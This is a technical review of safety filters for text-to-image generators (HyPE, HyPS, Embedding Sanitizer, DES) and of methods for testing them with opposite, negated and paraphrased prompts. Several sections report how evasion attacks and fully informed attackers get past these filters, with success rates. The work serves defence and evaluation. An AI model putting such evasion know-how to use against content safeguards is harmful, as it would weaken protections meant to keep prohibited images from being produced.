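Disciplined Diffusion, described by Zhang and colleagues, compares each prompt with stored examples of both harmful and harmless prompts. A filter can instead learn only what harmless prompts look like and treat everything else as suspect. In principle, the operator then doesn't have to anticipate every way of asking for a prohibited picture, but the filter may also block unusual, harmless prompts. The system can refuse a flagged prompt or rewrite it into something safe. It can rewrite a prompt by replacing a word with its opposite, so the closeness of opposites in the embedding space matters for rewriting too.

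### Hyperbolic space and HySAC

HyPE, a filter of this kind, depends on an encoder called HySAC, which places prompts in hyperbolic space. Room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A circle with a radius of 10 has a circumference of about 69,000 in standard hyperbolic space, compared with about 63 on a flat surface. The extra room suits concepts that branch like a tree. "Animal" can lie near the centre, "dog" further out and "spaniel" further still, with room for every other breed.

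*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to safety by treating unsafe content as a special case of its safe counterpart. For example, "a violent crowd" is "a crowd" with a detail added. The paper's model, HySAC, is trained to place the safe text closest to the centre, followed outwards by the safe image, the unsafe text and the unsafe image.

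To get this order, they fine-tuned CLIP on ViSU, a collection of 165,000 sets that each contain a safe caption, a safe image and an unsafe version of both. A contrastive loss keeps matching texts and images together, and it also pulls each unsafe caption towards the safe image from its set. A second loss gives every point a cone that opens away from the centre, and penalises a special case that lies outside the cone of its more general version. At standard curvature, the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is

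arcsin(0.2 / |*q*|)

where |*q*| is the length of the point's ordinary coordinates. The angle is 30° at a length of 0.4 and about 6° at a length of 2, so cones get narrower further out. "A violent crowd" therefore has to lie roughly beyond the picture of the harmless crowd, as seen from the centre.

HySAC uses the length of a prompt's embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. The embedding's direction can represent the prompt's subject while its distance from the centre represents how unsafe the prompt is, so a safe and an unsafe prompt about a crowd can share a direction and still be easy to tell apart.

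The curved space doesn't achieve this by itself. Frias showed that mapping finished embeddings into hyperbolic space left every ranking unchanged, and Poppi and colleagues' results suggest that the training matters more. They moved the embeddings of unsafe captions towards the centre of the space, then used them to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. The safe counterpart came first 30.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for ordinary CLIP. Without the loss that orders safe and unsafe content, the figure was 1.4%. Two other hyperbolic training methods, applied to the same data, scored 2.3% and 1.5%.

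HySAC can also filter images by applying a threshold on distance. On 442 images from online sources, it missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones and flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. An ordinary classifier built on CLIP missed 11.0% of the unsafe images but flagged only 0.1% of the safe ones. Poppi and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.9% for HySAC, which can't be right if these error rates are, because they would give an accuracy of at least 83.5% on any mix of safe and unsafe images.

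A violent crowd is a special case of a crowd but not of a peaceful crowd, so the idea of a special case fits opposites less well. Unsafe prompts can also be general, such as "violence", while a harmless prompt can run to fifty words of detail. Training may overcome both problems, but a builder should check that HySAC's distances reflect safety rather than the amount of detail in a prompt.

### One radius around the harmless prompts

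HyPE needs only one more number, a radius. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, who describe it in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (April 2026), fix the centre at the origin of the hyperbolic space and choose the radius *R* that minimises

½*R*² + (1 / (*n*ν)) × (the sum of max(0, *d* − *R*) over *n* harmless prompts)

Here *d* is a prompt's distance from the centre. The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises every harmless prompt outside it. The constant ν sets the balance between them.

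Suppose ν is 0.2 and ten harmless prompts lie at distances of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.90. A radius of 0.90 covers all ten and gives a loss of 0.405. The best radius is 0.63, which leaves one prompt outside and lowers the loss to 0.333. Shrinking the radius further to 0.60 leaves three outside and raises the loss to 0.350.

HyPE computes a new prompt's distance from the centre and blocks the prompt if that distance is greater than *R*. At standard curvature, hyperbolic coordinates include an extra first number, which is 1 at the centre and grows outwards. The distance is the inverse hyperbolic cosine (arccosh) of that number. Suppose "a peaceful crowd" has a first coordinate of 1.20 and "a violent crowd" has 1.35. Their distances are 0.62 and 0.81, so with an *R* of 0.7, for example, HyPE allows the first prompt and blocks the second.

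The best radius, found by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, leaves a fraction of about ν*R* of the training prompts outside. HyPE uses a ν of 0.0325, so a radius of 1 would leave out about 3%. The method is therefore close to choosing a threshold from harmless prompts, as Li and colleagues do. A larger ν means a smaller radius and more blocked prompts. The main text of the HyPE paper reverses this effect, but the appendix is correct.

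HyPE doesn't need hyperbolic space to decide whether to block a prompt. HySAC produces an ordinary vector, scales it and maps it onto a curved surface, where its distance from the centre equals the scaled vector's length. HyPE's rule is therefore equivalent to blocking any prompt whose scaled vector is longer than *R*. The curved space matters during HySAC's training, which arranges the lengths so that this rule works.

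HyPE has learned from harmful prompts, although Maljkovic and colleagues say that they trained it only on harmless ones. They fitted the radius only to harmless prompts, but they chose ν using harmful validation prompts, and HyPE's encoder, HySAC, learned from ViSU's unsafe captions and images. An operator who wants to cover a new kind of prohibited content may therefore have to retrain the encoder, not just collect more harmless prompts.

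When Maljkovic and colleagues tried a similar method with ordinary CLIP embeddings, it caught 96% of harmful prompts but also blocked nearly all the harmless ones. (The printed precision of 0.08 doesn't fit the F1 score of 0.66, which implies about 0.50.) The comparison shows that HySAC's training helps, but not that hyperbolic space does, because they didn't test a flat encoder trained on the same pairs.

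### Comparison with five detectors

Maljkovic and colleagues compared HyPE with five other detectors on six collections of prompts. Three collections contain matched pairs: 5,000 from ViSU, 905 from a collection called MMA and 182 from SneakyPrompt. The others are 30,000 harmless COCO captions, 340 harmful prompts from I2P, and NSFW-56k, whose 56,000 prompts are machine-written descriptions of unsafe images. The table shows the F1 score for the pairs and percentages for the rest:

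| Detector | ViSU (F1) | MMA (F1) | SneakyPrompt (F1) | I2P caught (%) | NSFW-56k caught (%) | COCO wrongly blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Classifier | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 65 | 95 | 39 |
| DiffGuard | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 28 | 89 | 1 |
| Detoxify | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 3 | 34 | 1 |
| Latent Guard | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 35 | 52 | 16 |
| GuardT2I | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 26 | 9 | 23 |
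| HyPE | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 66 | 99 | 1 |

HyPE has or ties for the best score in every column. It had an advantage on ViSU, since its encoder and radius both came from ViSU's training set, but its results on NSFW-56k and COCO are also very good. It still missed a third of the I2P prompts. Whether some of those should be blocked may be a matter of policy, as one of the prompts labelled harmful asks for a photo of Donald Trump with a gun at a protest.

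The result for at least one of HyPE's competitors, DiffGuard, looks wrong. DiffGuard's precision and recall on ViSU imply that it flagged 97% of the harmless prompts, yet it flagged only 1% of COCO captions and about 1% of the harmless prompts in an adversarial test built from ViSU. Someone may have swapped the labels in one test. HyPE's lead over DiffGuard on ViSU is therefore unreliable, though HyPE's own scores don't depend on DiffGuard's.

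HyPE's F1 score on the SneakyPrompt pairs obscures how many harmless prompts it blocked. Its precision was 0.68 and its recall 0.93, which, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, means it blocked about 44% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% of COCO captions. One of these prompts describes a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man, so many of them may lie close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. HyPE blocked only about 2% of the harmless prompts in the MMA pairs, which the same language model wrote, so the false-positive rate depends heavily on the examples. None of the six collections tests opposites separately.

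Unfamiliar language also causes false positives. Maljkovic and colleagues translated the ViSU test prompts into Spanish, French and Italian, and HyPE still caught 84% to 90% of the harmful ones. But its precision fell from 0.98 to between 0.73 and 0.78, so it must have blocked roughly 24% to 33% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2% in English. A filter that flags unusual prompts as harmful needs harmless examples from all its users, including those who write in other languages or about specialist subjects.

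### Results under evasion

HyPE also did better than most of the other detectors on prompts designed to evade filters. This table shows the share of harmful prompts that three of the detectors caught:

| Evasion | HyPE (%) | NSFW Classifier (%) | Latent Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text aimed at HySAC's encoder | 93 | 99 | 80 |
| SneakyPrompt applied to ViSU | 67 | 65 | 18 |
| Mild paraphrase, tailored to each detector | 67 | 65 | 0 |
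| Stronger paraphrase, tailored to each detector | 58 | 57 | 0 |

HyPE's main advantage over the NSFW Classifier is that it produces fewer false positives. In these tests, 97% to 98% of the prompts that HyPE flagged were harmful, compared with 62% to 65% for the classifier. But HyPE misses a third of SneakyPrompt's output, so it can't be the only defence on a public service.

Maljkovic and colleagues then gave a simulated attacker full access to the encoder and the radius. HyPE's detection rate fell from 99% to 12% as the attacker put more effort into evading it. They argue that this is less serious than it looks, because prompts that got past HyPE had lost much of their harmful meaning. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for its own filter. The argument makes sense, since HySAC's distances should track harmful meaning, but Maljkovic and colleagues support it only with sample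 prompts and images. They don't report how many of the prompts that got through produced an unsafe picture, which an operator would need to know. They have also published their code, so an outsider could prepare evasions on a similar copy of the filter.

### Replacing a word with its opposite

HyPS, the companion to HyPE, rewrites flagged prompts instead of refusing them. It first measures how much each word contributed to HyPE's decision, using a technique called integrated gradients that adds up the effect of gradually introducing each word's embedding. In "a violent crowd fills the square", "violent" should get the highest score. HyPS can then deal with the word in three ways:

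- It deletes the word.
- It replaces the word with an antonym from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus, and deletes it if there is no suitable antonym.
- It uses the thesaurus first, and asks a language model for a safe replacement if there is no suitable antonym.

When the thesaurus offers several antonyms, HyPS picks the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the original word. This relies on opposites lying close together, so that the swap should keep the rest of the prompt's meaning intact. But it also selects the antonym that changes the embedding least. Suppose "nonviolent" has a similarity of 0.90 to "violent" and "peaceful" has 0.80. HyPS would pick "nonviolent", although Das and colleagues rejected that word as a reference for Espresso and CLIP handles negation badly. A better rule might be to choose the closest antonym that is at least a minimum distance from the harmful word.

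Replacing a word with its antonym can also produce the wrong meaning when the prompt contains a negation. If HyPE flags "a crowd with no violent behaviour" and HyPS replaces "violent" with "peaceful", the result is "a crowd with no peaceful behaviour". The language model might avoid this mistake, but HyPS uses it only when the thesaurus has no suitable antonym.

### How far the rewritten prompt moves

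Rewriting often doesn't move a prompt far enough for HyPE to accept it. After deletion, HyPE accepted 85% of the prompts it had previously flagged. With the thesaurus and language model, it accepted only 65%, so it still flagged about one rewrite in three. Even these rates are generous, because HyPS used HyPE's own score to choose which words to change. An unrelated filter would be a fairer test.

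The other measurements compare the rewritten prompt with the original. With the thesaurus and language model, the average similarity was 0.87 using CLIP and 0.82 using SBERT, a general sentence encoder. Maljkovic and colleagues take this as evidence that the rewrite preserves the user's intent. It may do so, but a prompt that kept all its harmful content would score even higher. A similarity filter with the original prompt on its list would still block a rewrite that scored 0.87 if the filter's threshold were below that.

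Their image-search experiment is more informative. They took 3,702 unsafe captions, rewrote them, and used CLIP to find the closest images in a collection. The top result was never safe with the original captions, but it was safe about 49% of the time after rewriting, whichever method HyPS used. For about 7% of the rewritten captions, the top result was the correct image for the original caption, again with almost no difference between methods. Antonyms and a language model therefore did no better than simple deletion in this test.

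An image generator may respond differently than an image search to the same embedding. For generation, Maljkovic and colleagues show a few examples and report that pictures from rewritten prompts match the original harmful description less well. They don't count how many of those pictures are unsafe.

Work on other defences supports the concern about distance. *DTVI* (2026) first removes the most obviously unsafe part of a prompt's embedding. Because the result may still lie near unsafe prompts, it then moves the embedding again, along the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts, and limits the total change so that the prompt remains recognisable. *SafeText* (2025) found that how harmful a picture is depends more on the embedding's direction than on its length, while the quality of pictures from safe prompts depends on both. A builder should therefore judge a rewrite by whether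 its direction has changed in a way that matters to the generator.

HyPS also depends on HyPE to find the prompts that need rewriting, and leaves the rest unchanged. *PromptSafe* (2025) similarly depends on a score of how harmful a prompt is, which determines how strongly it alters the embedding. The defence weakened considerably when attackers who knew its design targeted that score.

### Subtracting the unsafe part of an embedding

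A system can also change the embedding and leave the words alone. Embedding Sanitizer, which Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, describe, adds a small network after the text encoder. One part of the network predicts the unsafe component of each word's vector. Another gives the word a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The system then computes

new vector = original vector − α × score × unsafe component

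and passes the result to the generator. The operator sets the strength α, which is 3 by default.

In the two-number encoder, "a violent crowd" is at (4, 1) and "a peaceful crowd" is at (4, −1), so the unsafe component is (0, 2). With a score of 1 and an α of 1, subtracting it produces exactly the peaceful prompt, which has a similarity of 0.88 to the original. With an α of 3, the result is (4, −5), and the similarity falls to 0.42. The network can therefore move a prompt beyond its opposite on the antonym path, which replacing a word can't do, but the result may no longer resemble anything the generator has learned to draw.

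Qiu and colleagues trained the network with just seven pairs of words, including "violent" and "peaceful", "hateful" and "loving", and "nude" and "dressed". They put the harmful words into random strings of other words, made a second version of each string with the opposites swapped in, and trained the network to give both versions the same embedding. They also trained it to leave COCO captions unchanged.

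The network processes both versions before the comparison, which helps it handle synonyms that appear in both. When Qiu and colleagues processed only the harmful version, the reduction in unsafe content on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 85% to 57%. But making the two versions match doesn't specify which one is right, so the network could in theory turn "peaceful" into "violent". The COCO captions must help prevent this, and without them the images matched their prompts much less well.

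The scores show that the network has learned more than seven words. It gives "naked" a score of 0.90, although that word wasn't in the training pairs, and gives "suit" 0.64 in "birthday suit" but 0.05 in "formal suit". However, it probably hasn't learned how "no" changes a phrase, because it was trained on random strings of words, which have no grammar. It may treat "no violent behaviour" much like "violent behaviour", so operators should test negated prompts separately.

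On I2P prompts, automatic detectors found 75% fewer unsafe items overall with Embedding Sanitizer, including 90% fewer for sexual content, 81% fewer for violence and 67% fewer for illegal activity. The best competing method achieved a 57% reduction overall. On three sets of adversarial prompts for sexual content, Embedding Sanitizer's average reduction was 92%, compared with 76% for Stable Diffusion's own image filter. Ordinary pictures matched their captions almost as well as they did without protection, with average scores of 31.00 and 31.31 respectively.

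The network has 43 million parameters, takes about an hour to train on one graphics card and adds almost no time to generating a picture. It works with any generator that uses the same text encoder. Qiu and colleagues tested it only against attackers who couldn't see inside the system, and anyone with the model's weights could remove the network. They also trained a text encoder to imitate the protected embeddings, which makes the defence harder to remove but lowered the average reduction on adversarial prompts to 81%.

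### Retraining the text encoder

Ahn and Jung's DES (Distorting Embedding Space), presented in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025), retrains the text encoder so that unsafe prompts get the embeddings of safe ones. For each unsafe prompt, they choose the safe prompt with the lowest similarity from 6,911 in CoPro, which is the opposite of how HyPS chooses its targets. Even these safe prompts had a positive similarity to "nudity", so Ahn and Jung also subtract the "nudity" direction from each target.

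Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The unsafe loss is 1 minus the similarity between an unsafe prompt's new embedding and its target.
- The safe loss is 1 minus the similarity between a safe prompt's new and original embeddings, plus the same quantity after adding the "nudity" direction to the new one.
- The nudity loss is 1 minus the similarity between the new embedding of "nudity" and the embedding of an empty prompt.

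The extra part of the safe loss lets ambiguous prompts change more than prompts that are clearly unrelated to nudity. This strengthens the protection, but harmless prompts near the boundary, such as a swimmer on a beach, may change the most. Ahn and Jung measure ordinary image quality with COCO captions, which would reveal little of this effect.

The table shows how often evasions produced nudity. AdvUnlearn, the strongest earlier method on average, also retrains the text encoder:

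| Test | No protection (%) | AdvUnlearn (%) | DES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 78.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial text, FLUX.1 | 56.4 | – | 8.9 |
| Attackers with full access, average of four methods | 75.7 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Attackers with full access, method that worked best against both defences (UDA) | 95.8 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Concept inversion | 35.1 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

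The abstract gives 9.47% for FLUX.1, but the four separate results average 8.86%. DES was only slightly harder to evade than AdvUnlearn but clearly better at preserving ordinary pictures, with a match score of 25.5, compared with 23.8 for AdvUnlearn and 26.5 for the original generator.

Ahn and Jung's figures for concept inversion are probably too optimistic, because they are far below those in *BARRIER*, both without protection and with AdvUnlearn. Ahn and Jung probably ran a weaker version of the test, so the 5.8% for DES may also be too low.

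DES adds no time to image generation because it only changes the encoder's weights. Training took 90 seconds for the small CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For T5-XXL, a much larger encoder used in newer generators, it took more than five hours on Ahn and Jung's hardware.

Retraining the encoder can also disable other defences. DES gives "nudity" almost the same embedding as an empty prompt, so safety guidance that steers away from that word should stop working. Shin and colleagues found the same effect after concept removal. A prompt filter that uses the generator's embeddings would have the same problem, because the embeddings of unsafe prompts would now resemble those of safe ones. An operator could keep such a filter working by running it on a copy of the original encoder.

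### Comparing the two methods

Embedding Sanitizer and DES make different compromises:

| | Embedding Sanitizer | DES |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the system | extra network after the encoder | new weights for the encoder |
| Where an unsafe prompt moves | towards its opposite | towards the least similar safe prompt |
| Training examples | seven word pairs and COCO captions | 6,911 prompt pairs |
| Strength after training | adjustable | fixed |
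| Test with a fully informed attacker | none | 6.5% success on average |

The results for DES and Embedding Sanitizer aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different settings and Embedding Sanitizer covered seven concepts at once. On I2P prompts, DES reduced detected nudity by 98%, compared with 90% for Embedding Sanitizer. A version of DES trained on more concepts reduced violence by 90%, compared with 81%. DES looks stronger, but it may give users a picture that has little to do with their request. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an adversarial prompt produced a painting of a fox. Moving an embedding towards an opposite concept should preserve more of the original scene.

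Covering many concepts makes both methods harder to adjust. Embedding Sanitizer uses one strength setting for all of them, so an operator can't be strict about nudity and lenient about violence. When Ahn and Jung extended DES to violence, hate and other categories, the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts fell from 25.5 to 24.9, and another measure of image quality also got worse. *When Safety Collides* (2026) found a related problem in methods that steer a generator away from several kinds of harm. The steering directions partly cancelled when combined, which left some categories with much weaker protection.

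There is some evidence that changes to embeddings can be selective. *Keep It CALM* (2026) removed a single component, representing all unsafe content, from the embeddings of three text encoders. This changed the embeddings of unsafe prompts more than those of ordinary prompts or harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Operators who can't train any models could also consider the method in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which adjusts the prompt's embedding during image generation according to how safe the finished picture is likely to be.

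### When to block and when to rewrite

Whether to block or rewrite a prompt depends on what happens when the filter is wrong. If it blocks a harmless prompt, the user sees a refusal and can complain or try again, but if it rewrites "a violent storm at sea" as "a peaceful storm at sea", the user gets the wrong picture and may not know why. For a prohibited prompt, blocking is safer, because a rewrite can fail.

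In an earlier example, a filter flagged 850 prohibited prompts and about 2,850 harmless ones. Blocking them all frustrates 2,850 people but produces no prohibited pictures from those prompts. If the operator rewrites them all and 10% of the rewritten prohibited prompts still produce a prohibited picture, the image filter has 85 more pictures to catch. The 10% is invented. To find the real figure, an operator would have to generate pictures from rewritten prompts and have people review them.

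Blocking is better when the prohibited concept is the whole point of the request, since removing it leaves nothing worth drawing. It is also better for illegal content and anything else so serious that even a few failures would be unacceptable. Rewriting is more useful when one word causes the problem and the rest of the prompt describes a reasonable picture. The system should then show the new wording and let the user accept or change it. It should also check the rewritten prompt with a filter that wasn't used in the rewriting, block the prompt if it fails, and run the image filter as usual.

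Embedding Sanitizer and DES don't produce a new wording to show the user. They are better suited to running on every prompt that gets past the filter, where they can reduce the harm from any it missed. Qiu and colleagues also suggest using a higher strength for users who repeatedly break the rules.

For prompts that exclude something, deleting the whole negated phrase is probably better than blocking the prompt or substituting an antonym. "A crowd with no violent behaviour" becomes "a crowd", which is less likely to trigger the filter and no longer mentions violence that the generator might draw by mistake. However, the system has to identify the phrase correctly. Deleting "no survivors" from "a battle with no survivors" leaves "a battle", which the filter should still judge on its own.

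## Testing a filter with opposite pairs

Whether a system blocks flagged prompts or rewrites them, its operator needs to know how often it misjudges opposites and negations. The usual test sets can't show this, because they contain few opposites and combine all harmless prompts into one score. *HateCheck* (2020) addresses a similar problem in hate-speech detection by splitting its examples into 29 separate tests, 18 with hateful text and 11 with harmless text. Each harmless example differs as little as possible from a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". A detector that reacts mostly to the topic can pass the hateful tests and still fail the harmless ones, and separate scores reveal this.

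### Five sets for each concept

The same format works for image prompts. For each prohibited concept, the builder picks an ordinary scene and describes it in five ways:

| Set | Example | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "a violent protest outside a town hall" | block |
| Synonym | "rioters attacking police outside a town hall" | block |
| Opposite | "a peaceful protest outside a town hall" | let through |
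| Negated | "a protest with no violence outside a town hall" | let through |
| Matched neutral | "a protest outside a town hall" | let through |

Comparing the sets helps find the cause of an error. A filter that blocks both the peaceful protest and the plain one is probably reacting to protests. If it blocks only the peaceful one, the word "peaceful" moves the prompt closer to "violent". The builder can also count the scenes in which the opposite scores above the synonym, since changing the threshold can't fix those.

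The negated and opposite sets, like a filter's training data, need some prohibited prompts. Otherwise, a filter could score well by allowing every prompt that contains "no" or "peaceful". Park and colleagues criticise two earlier benchmarks for a similar shortcut, because every caption with a negation in them is wrong. HateCheck avoids this with two negation tests, which *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists with 140 and 133 examples. In one, the negation produces a hateful statement (that a group's lives do not matter), and in the other a harmless one (that nobody in the group deserves to die). For violence, the builder could add "a violent protest with no police in sight" and "rioters attacking a peaceful protest". Both are prohibited, so errors on them belong on separate lines from errors on allowed prompts.

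Automatically removing near-duplicates can damage a test like this. Cheng and colleagues removed them from OVERT by discarding prompts whose similarity exceeded 0.9 or 0.7, depending on how they had made the prompts. That was reasonable for their purpose, but doing the same across the five sets would delete many of the opposites, because they lie so close to the explicit prompts. It is safer to remove duplicates within each set.

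Labels need checking by hand. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model turn harmless questions into image prompts, a question about what forgery is became a request to show someone forging a signature on a cheque. They used the same model to filter out such prompts, then had people check 100 prompts per category. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts that the model had labelled harmless were harmless. That is good for an automatic method, but if 8% of the prompts labelled harmless were harmful, a perfect filter would appear to have a false positive rate of 8%. Someone should at least read every prompt that the filter seems to get wrong. For the negated set, they should also look at what the generator draws.

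### Why one average isn't enough

Here are invented results for two filters, with the share of wrong decisions in each set:

| Set | Filter A (%) | Filter B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 | 14 |
| Synonym | 4 | 26 |
| Opposite | 38 | 12 |
| Negated | 30 | 18 |
| Matched neutral | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 15 | 15 |

The two filters have the same average, so an operator couldn't use it to choose between them. Filter A wrongly blocks some requests for peaceful scenes, but it might suit a service for children. Filter B misses a quarter of the paraphrased violence, which might be acceptable if a strong image filter runs after it.

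Real filters' miss rates vary even more from one collection to another. *SafeGuider* reports that Microsoft's Azure moderation service missed 2% of Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts and 82% of I2P's. Its average miss rate across all six collections of sexual prompts in that comparison was 39%. Miss rates alone are also misleading, because a developer can lower them by making the filter refuse more harmless prompts. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, systems that gave safe responses to more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

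Each concept also needs its own results. *HateModerate* (2023) measures failures for each clause of a content policy, partly because HateCheck focuses on sentence structure and covers few kinds of hateful content. The five sets are similarly narrow if a builder writes them only for violence and assumes that the filter will handle nudity the same way.

### What a few hundred prompts can show

A filter that catches all 300 explicit prompts in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, because a filter with that miss rate has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of catching all 300. In general, if a filter makes no errors on *n* prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

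SafeGuider reports a miss rate of 0.01% for its own filter on Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts. But several of the other filters' rates on that collection are consistent with a total of 243 prompts, so one miss would be 0.41%. The 0.01% presumably means no misses, and the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

When a test does find errors, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true rate. For *k* errors in *n* prompts, its 95% limits are

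(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

Das and colleagues report that Espresso's nudity check wrongly blocked 1% of 200 harmless images, or about two. For two errors in 200, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The 14% miss rate has a narrower interval relative to its size, roughly 11% to 18%.

These ranges matter because prohibited prompts are usually rare. If 1% of traffic is prohibited, 10,000 requests include 100 prohibited ones, and a filter with a 14% miss rate blocks 86 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it also blocks 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests, so only 86 of its 185 blocks, or about 46%, are correct. That share would be about 75% at the low end of the interval for the false positive rate and about 20% at the high end. A test with 200 harmless examples therefore can't show whether most of the requests a filter blocks are prohibited.

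The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. For characters and celebrities, Das and colleagues tested 200 images per concept, but generated them from only 10 prompts. Images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If *m* images share a prompt and their errors have a correlation of *r*, a common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 images per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 images provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. Three hundred prompts from a few templates have the same weakness, so adding new scenes improves the test more than rewording old ones.

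### Keeping the threshold and the test apart

A builder who picks a threshold, an opposite word or a training setting by its test results is picking partly on luck. Suppose 20 versions of a filter all have a true miss rate of 10% and their errors are independent. On 100 test prompts, the best version will typically miss only about 5%. The builder would then release it expecting about half as many misses as users will see.

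The remedy is to make these choices on one collection and measure the errors once on another. Das and colleagues chose Espresso's acceptable concepts this way. All versions of a scene in the five sets have to go into the same collection. If "a violent protest outside a town hall" is used to set the threshold and the peaceful version is in the test, the test no longer measures performance on new scenes.

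Even a properly separated test can overstate a filter's performance when the training and test data come from the same source. *HateModerate* notes that ordinary held-out tests may overestimate a biased model's performance, since the test data can contain the same bias. The drop that Frias found on texts from a separate writing session suggests the easy precaution of having a second person write the test scenes. SafeGuider reports results for familiar and unfamiliar collections separately. Among sexual prompts with substituted wording, its filter missed 2.1% of those from its training source and 5.5% of those from I2P.

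Published error rates cannot replace this testing. *SafeGuider* reports that GuardT2I blocked 48% of ordinary COCO captions, but *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* reports 23% for the same filter. The two tests may have used different thresholds or captions. An operator who installed GuardT2I would need to measure the rate again at the threshold they use.

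### Why evaluators need to know the design

An evaluator who doesn't know how a filter works can only repeat tests that exposed weaknesses in other filters. Das and colleagues assume that attackers know about the defence, as is standard in security research, and call attackers without this knowledge "naïve".

HyPE caught 93% of the prompts aimed only at its encoder. When the simulated attacker also knew the filter's radius, HyPE caught 80% and 35% at the milder attack settings and 12% at the most evasive one. An operator who saw only the 93% would have been far too confident, so evaluators should report the whole range.

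Knowing the design also helps evaluators write better ordinary tests:

- An image filter that compares "violence" with "peaceful" needs pictures that contain both, such as a calm bystander at a riot.
- A filter that removes negated phrases needs sentences in which "no" applies to something irrelevant.
- A filter that learns what harmless prompts look like needs harmless prompts from specialists, such as surgeons and historians.

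Evaluators therefore need the concept list, the opposite terms, the encoder and the threshold. Operators who worry that sharing these details makes evasion easier can share them under a confidentiality agreement, and secrecy offers little protection anyway if the filter uses a public encoder. A second test by people without the details is still useful because it is closer to what most users will do.

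### When two filters share an encoder

Many operators run a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 20% of prohibited requests and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. But if they fail on exactly the same requests, the second filter adds nothing and both miss 20%. In between, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the miss rate of each filter and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12%, three times what independence would suggest.

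The most worrying combination is two prompt filters that use the same text encoder. If the encoder gives two texts nearly the same embedding, both filters will struggle to tell them apart, even if they apply different rules to it. Text optimised against that encoder may get past both. A prompt filter and an image filter that both use CLIP probably overlap less, because the image filter doesn't encode the user's prompt. They can still both fail on concepts that CLIP represents badly. Espresso also uses the same version of CLIP as the generator it protects, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

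SafeGuider's comparison suggests how much adding a different kind of filter can help. Stable Diffusion's image filter missed 94% of Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts, but a text classifier caught essentially all of them. But the image filter missed 21% of I2P's non-sexual prompts, while the classifier missed 48%. If those errors were independent, the two filters together would miss about 10% of these prompts. The paper doesn't count joint misses, so the true figure could be anything from 0% to 21%.

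The evaluator runs both filters on every prohibited prompt and records how many get past both, separately for the explicit and synonym sets. If the second filter misses 20% of prompts overall but 70% of those that the first one missed, it is a poor backup for the first, and a filter with a different encoder would probably help more than a better version of the same one. Using two filters also produces more false positives, as Espresso's separate checks do. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts can together block up to 2%.

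### When the text encoder changes

Most published tests use CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.x, but newer generators use different text encoders. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from CLIP-style encoders to T5, an encoder-decoder language model, and then to the kind of large language or vision-language model that powers chatbots, with Lumina-Image 2.0 as an example of the last group. The paper's own open generator, also called i1, uses a descendant of T5. *Lens* (2026) describes a generator that uses GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI.

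| Generator | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP (ViT-L/14) and T5-XXL |
| i1 | T5Gemma-2B |
| Lens | GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters) |

Some image generators may keep using CLIP. Zeng and colleagues found that adding a modern CLIP-style encoder to T5Gemma-2B improved their generator's results, although using a larger connecting layer after a single encoder was simpler.

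A filter that uses the generator's embeddings has to change with the encoder. It needs a new threshold, since similarity scores have a different scale in each encoder, and any trained layer needs retraining. SafeGuider reused its classifier on the CLIP part of FLUX.1 but had to retrain it for T5. On FLUX.1, 6.4% of I2P's sexual prompts succeeded, close to the 5.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a method can work with a new encoder even when its weights need retraining. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) found something similar for steering. A direction that represents safety in a language model still worked in several image generators after the researchers aligned the two models' internal spaces using only safe data. In the fastest version of FLUX.1, it cut the success rate of unsafe prompts from 31% to 4%. But in another generator, Z-Image, strong protection made pictures drift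 from their prompts much sooner.

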